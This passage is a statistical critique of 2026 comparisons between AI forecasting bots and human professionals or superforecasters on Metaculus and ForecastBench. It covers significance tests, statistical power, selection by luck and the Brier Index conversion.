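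The organizers also chose the bot team fairly. They ranked 173 bots on the questions that the professionals did not answer and combined the forecasts of the top ten. If they had picked the ten best bots on the questions used for the comparison, some would have made the team through luck on those questions.

In spring 2026, the bot team and the professionals had 99 scored questions in common. The bot team's average head-to-head score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes/no question, the bot team would score −1.25 if it gave 79% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 80%. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant (one-sided t-test, p = 0.247).

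The interval implies that the head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would need about 1,650 questions to detect it with 80% power. With 99 questions, its power would be about 10%.

The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A sign test would therefore have favored the professionals with a p-value of about 0.01, much smaller than the t-test's, as in the 40-question example.

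A different mix of questions could also have changed which team was ahead. The bot team trailed by 2.51 points on yes/no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numeric ones. If the tournament had used only yes/no and numeric questions, in equal numbers, the same averages would have put the bots about half a point ahead. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

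In the next result, published on 1 December, the bot team scored −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer interval in this table is calculated from that p-value.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
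| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The average over the first four seasons is −14.5, nearly six standard errors below zero, which is strong evidence that the professional team was better at the time. But the claim in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) that the professionals led "every season by a large margin" is too strong, since the interval for the fourth quarter of 2024 includes zero.

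The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is also about four standard errors, too large to be chance. It may not all be due to better bots, because the questions changed too. If the spring questions were easier, both teams would have been closer to the right answer and so closer to each other. Head-to-head scores account for question difficulty when comparing two teams in the same season, but not when comparing results across seasons.

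Chance could easily explain the change from spring to summer (p = 0.784). The p-values of 0.247 for spring and 0.935 for summer exaggerate the change because the spring value is one-sided. Its two-sided equivalent is 0.49.

The professionals beat the bots on the questions in both 2026 reports, as the titles state, but neither result shows that the professionals are better forecasters. Metaculus points out that the results don't show that the teams are equal either. Showing equality would require choosing in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, then checking that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, which is about the difference between forecasting 76% and 80% for an event that happens, the spring result would pass. The summer result would fail, even though its average is closer to zero.

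The individual leaderboard is harder to interpret. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and in summer only four did. The top professional's average peer score in spring was 25.3 (interval 18.9 to 31.7), and the best-ranked bot's was 20.5 (14.4 to 26.5). The intervals overlap, but a paired test could still show a difference. The two answered mostly the same questions, so a paired test could be much more precise than a comparison of the separate intervals.

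Metaculus also ranks individuals by total score, which treats a missed question as an average performance. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 23.2 on 71 questions. That was the fifth-highest average among the top 20, but the bot ranked 15th by total. Ranking by total discourages forecasters from answering only a few questions and hoping to get lucky, but the ranking then depends on participation as well as skill.

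### Superforecasters and AI systems on ForecastBench

ForecastBench originally compared all forecasters on the same questions. ForecastBench (2025) shows an early leaderboard with 422 dataset questions and 76 market questions, and gives a p-value comparing each forecaster with the leader. The leaderboard also included unresolved market questions, scored against the current crowd forecast. This is fair only if the crowd is right on average, since a forecaster who knows better than the crowd is penalized until the outcome is known.

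The human forecasts all date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. Of those, 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions have resolved. The AI systems now answer entirely different questions, including up to 3,076 market questions. The overall score weights the two types equally, so each of the superforecasters' market questions counts about nine times as much as one of their dataset questions.

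In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the leading AI systems with the superforecasters' median forecast. A bootstrap test of equal accuracy gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

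The test may have had little power, so these p-values are not evidence of parity. The intervals Dominus calculated in August show how much uncertainty remains on the market questions. Lower scores are better, and the market price on the day the forecasts were due scores zero.

| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score on market questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
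| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047. The two sets of questions don't overlap, so the forecasts can't be paired, and the errors in both scores add to the uncertainty. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor to 0.029 in Cassi's. The data are compatible with a superforecaster advantage as large as their measured lead over the market. More AI forecasts would narrow this interval only a little, because even if Cassi's score were known exactly, the 57 human questions alone would leave a margin of about 0.017 either way.

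The timing of information also matters at this scale. The market prices that ForecastBench gives forecasters are ten days old when the forecasts are due. On 3,175 questions, those prices had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for prices from the due date. A system that only looked up the latest price would beat one that copied the older price by 0.0076, more than Cassi's lead over the superforecasters.

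With so many entries, some will also rank highly by luck. A respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Suppose 20 systems were as good as the superforecasters, and each score had Cassi's standard error of about 0.009. If their errors were independent, the best system would appear to lead by 0.017 on average. Systems that answer the same questions have correlated errors, so the lead would be smaller, but it could still exceed 0.0047. Metaculus avoids this by choosing its bot team on separate questions.

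The institute also reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions. These 17 results are not independent, because all the submissions are compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, every system looks better relative to them.

Dominus tested whether the adjustment for difficulty favored either side. Across all entries, forecasters did better relative to the market when its price was near 50% than when it was near 0 or 100%, so the mix of questions could affect a side's score. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix improved their score by only 0.0006. This kind of uneven difficulty is therefore a much smaller problem than the small number of human questions.

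Other objections concern what the comparison measures. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered many questions under severe time constraints, and that AI developers can now prepare for dataset questions because their format and sources are public. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but these differences in conditions are real, and adjusting for question difficulty doesn't remove them. A reader commenting on an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute objected that the comparison instead disadvantages models, because a single model is compared with the median forecast of a human crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members' individual forecasts.

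The published scores need care too. ForecastBench converts its results to the Brier Index, where higher is better. For market questions the formula is

100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

where C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. Between April and August 2026, harder questions raised C by 37%, and the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although none of their forecasts had changed. An AI system's index from August therefore can't be compared with a human index from April. The Forecasting Research Institute has also acknowledged that the conversion doesn't preserve propriety in general, though it leaves the ranking unchanged.

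The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on an extrapolation from 2024 and that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. If AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, a paired test will again be possible.

### From rankings to claims of superiority

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. ForecastBench's results don't show that any system beats the superforecasters, and its intervals are too wide to establish equality. The cup adds little evidence on its own. It has about fifty questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, called its result a statistical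 dead heat. In the simulation, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about a quarter of tournaments of that size.

These rankings all use log or Brier scores, not calibration, to judge which forecaster is better. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarizes a study that did examine calibration, on about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some important areas. This helps someone decide whether to take a platform's 70% at face value, but it doesn't show which platform is best, since even an uninformative forecast can be calibrated.
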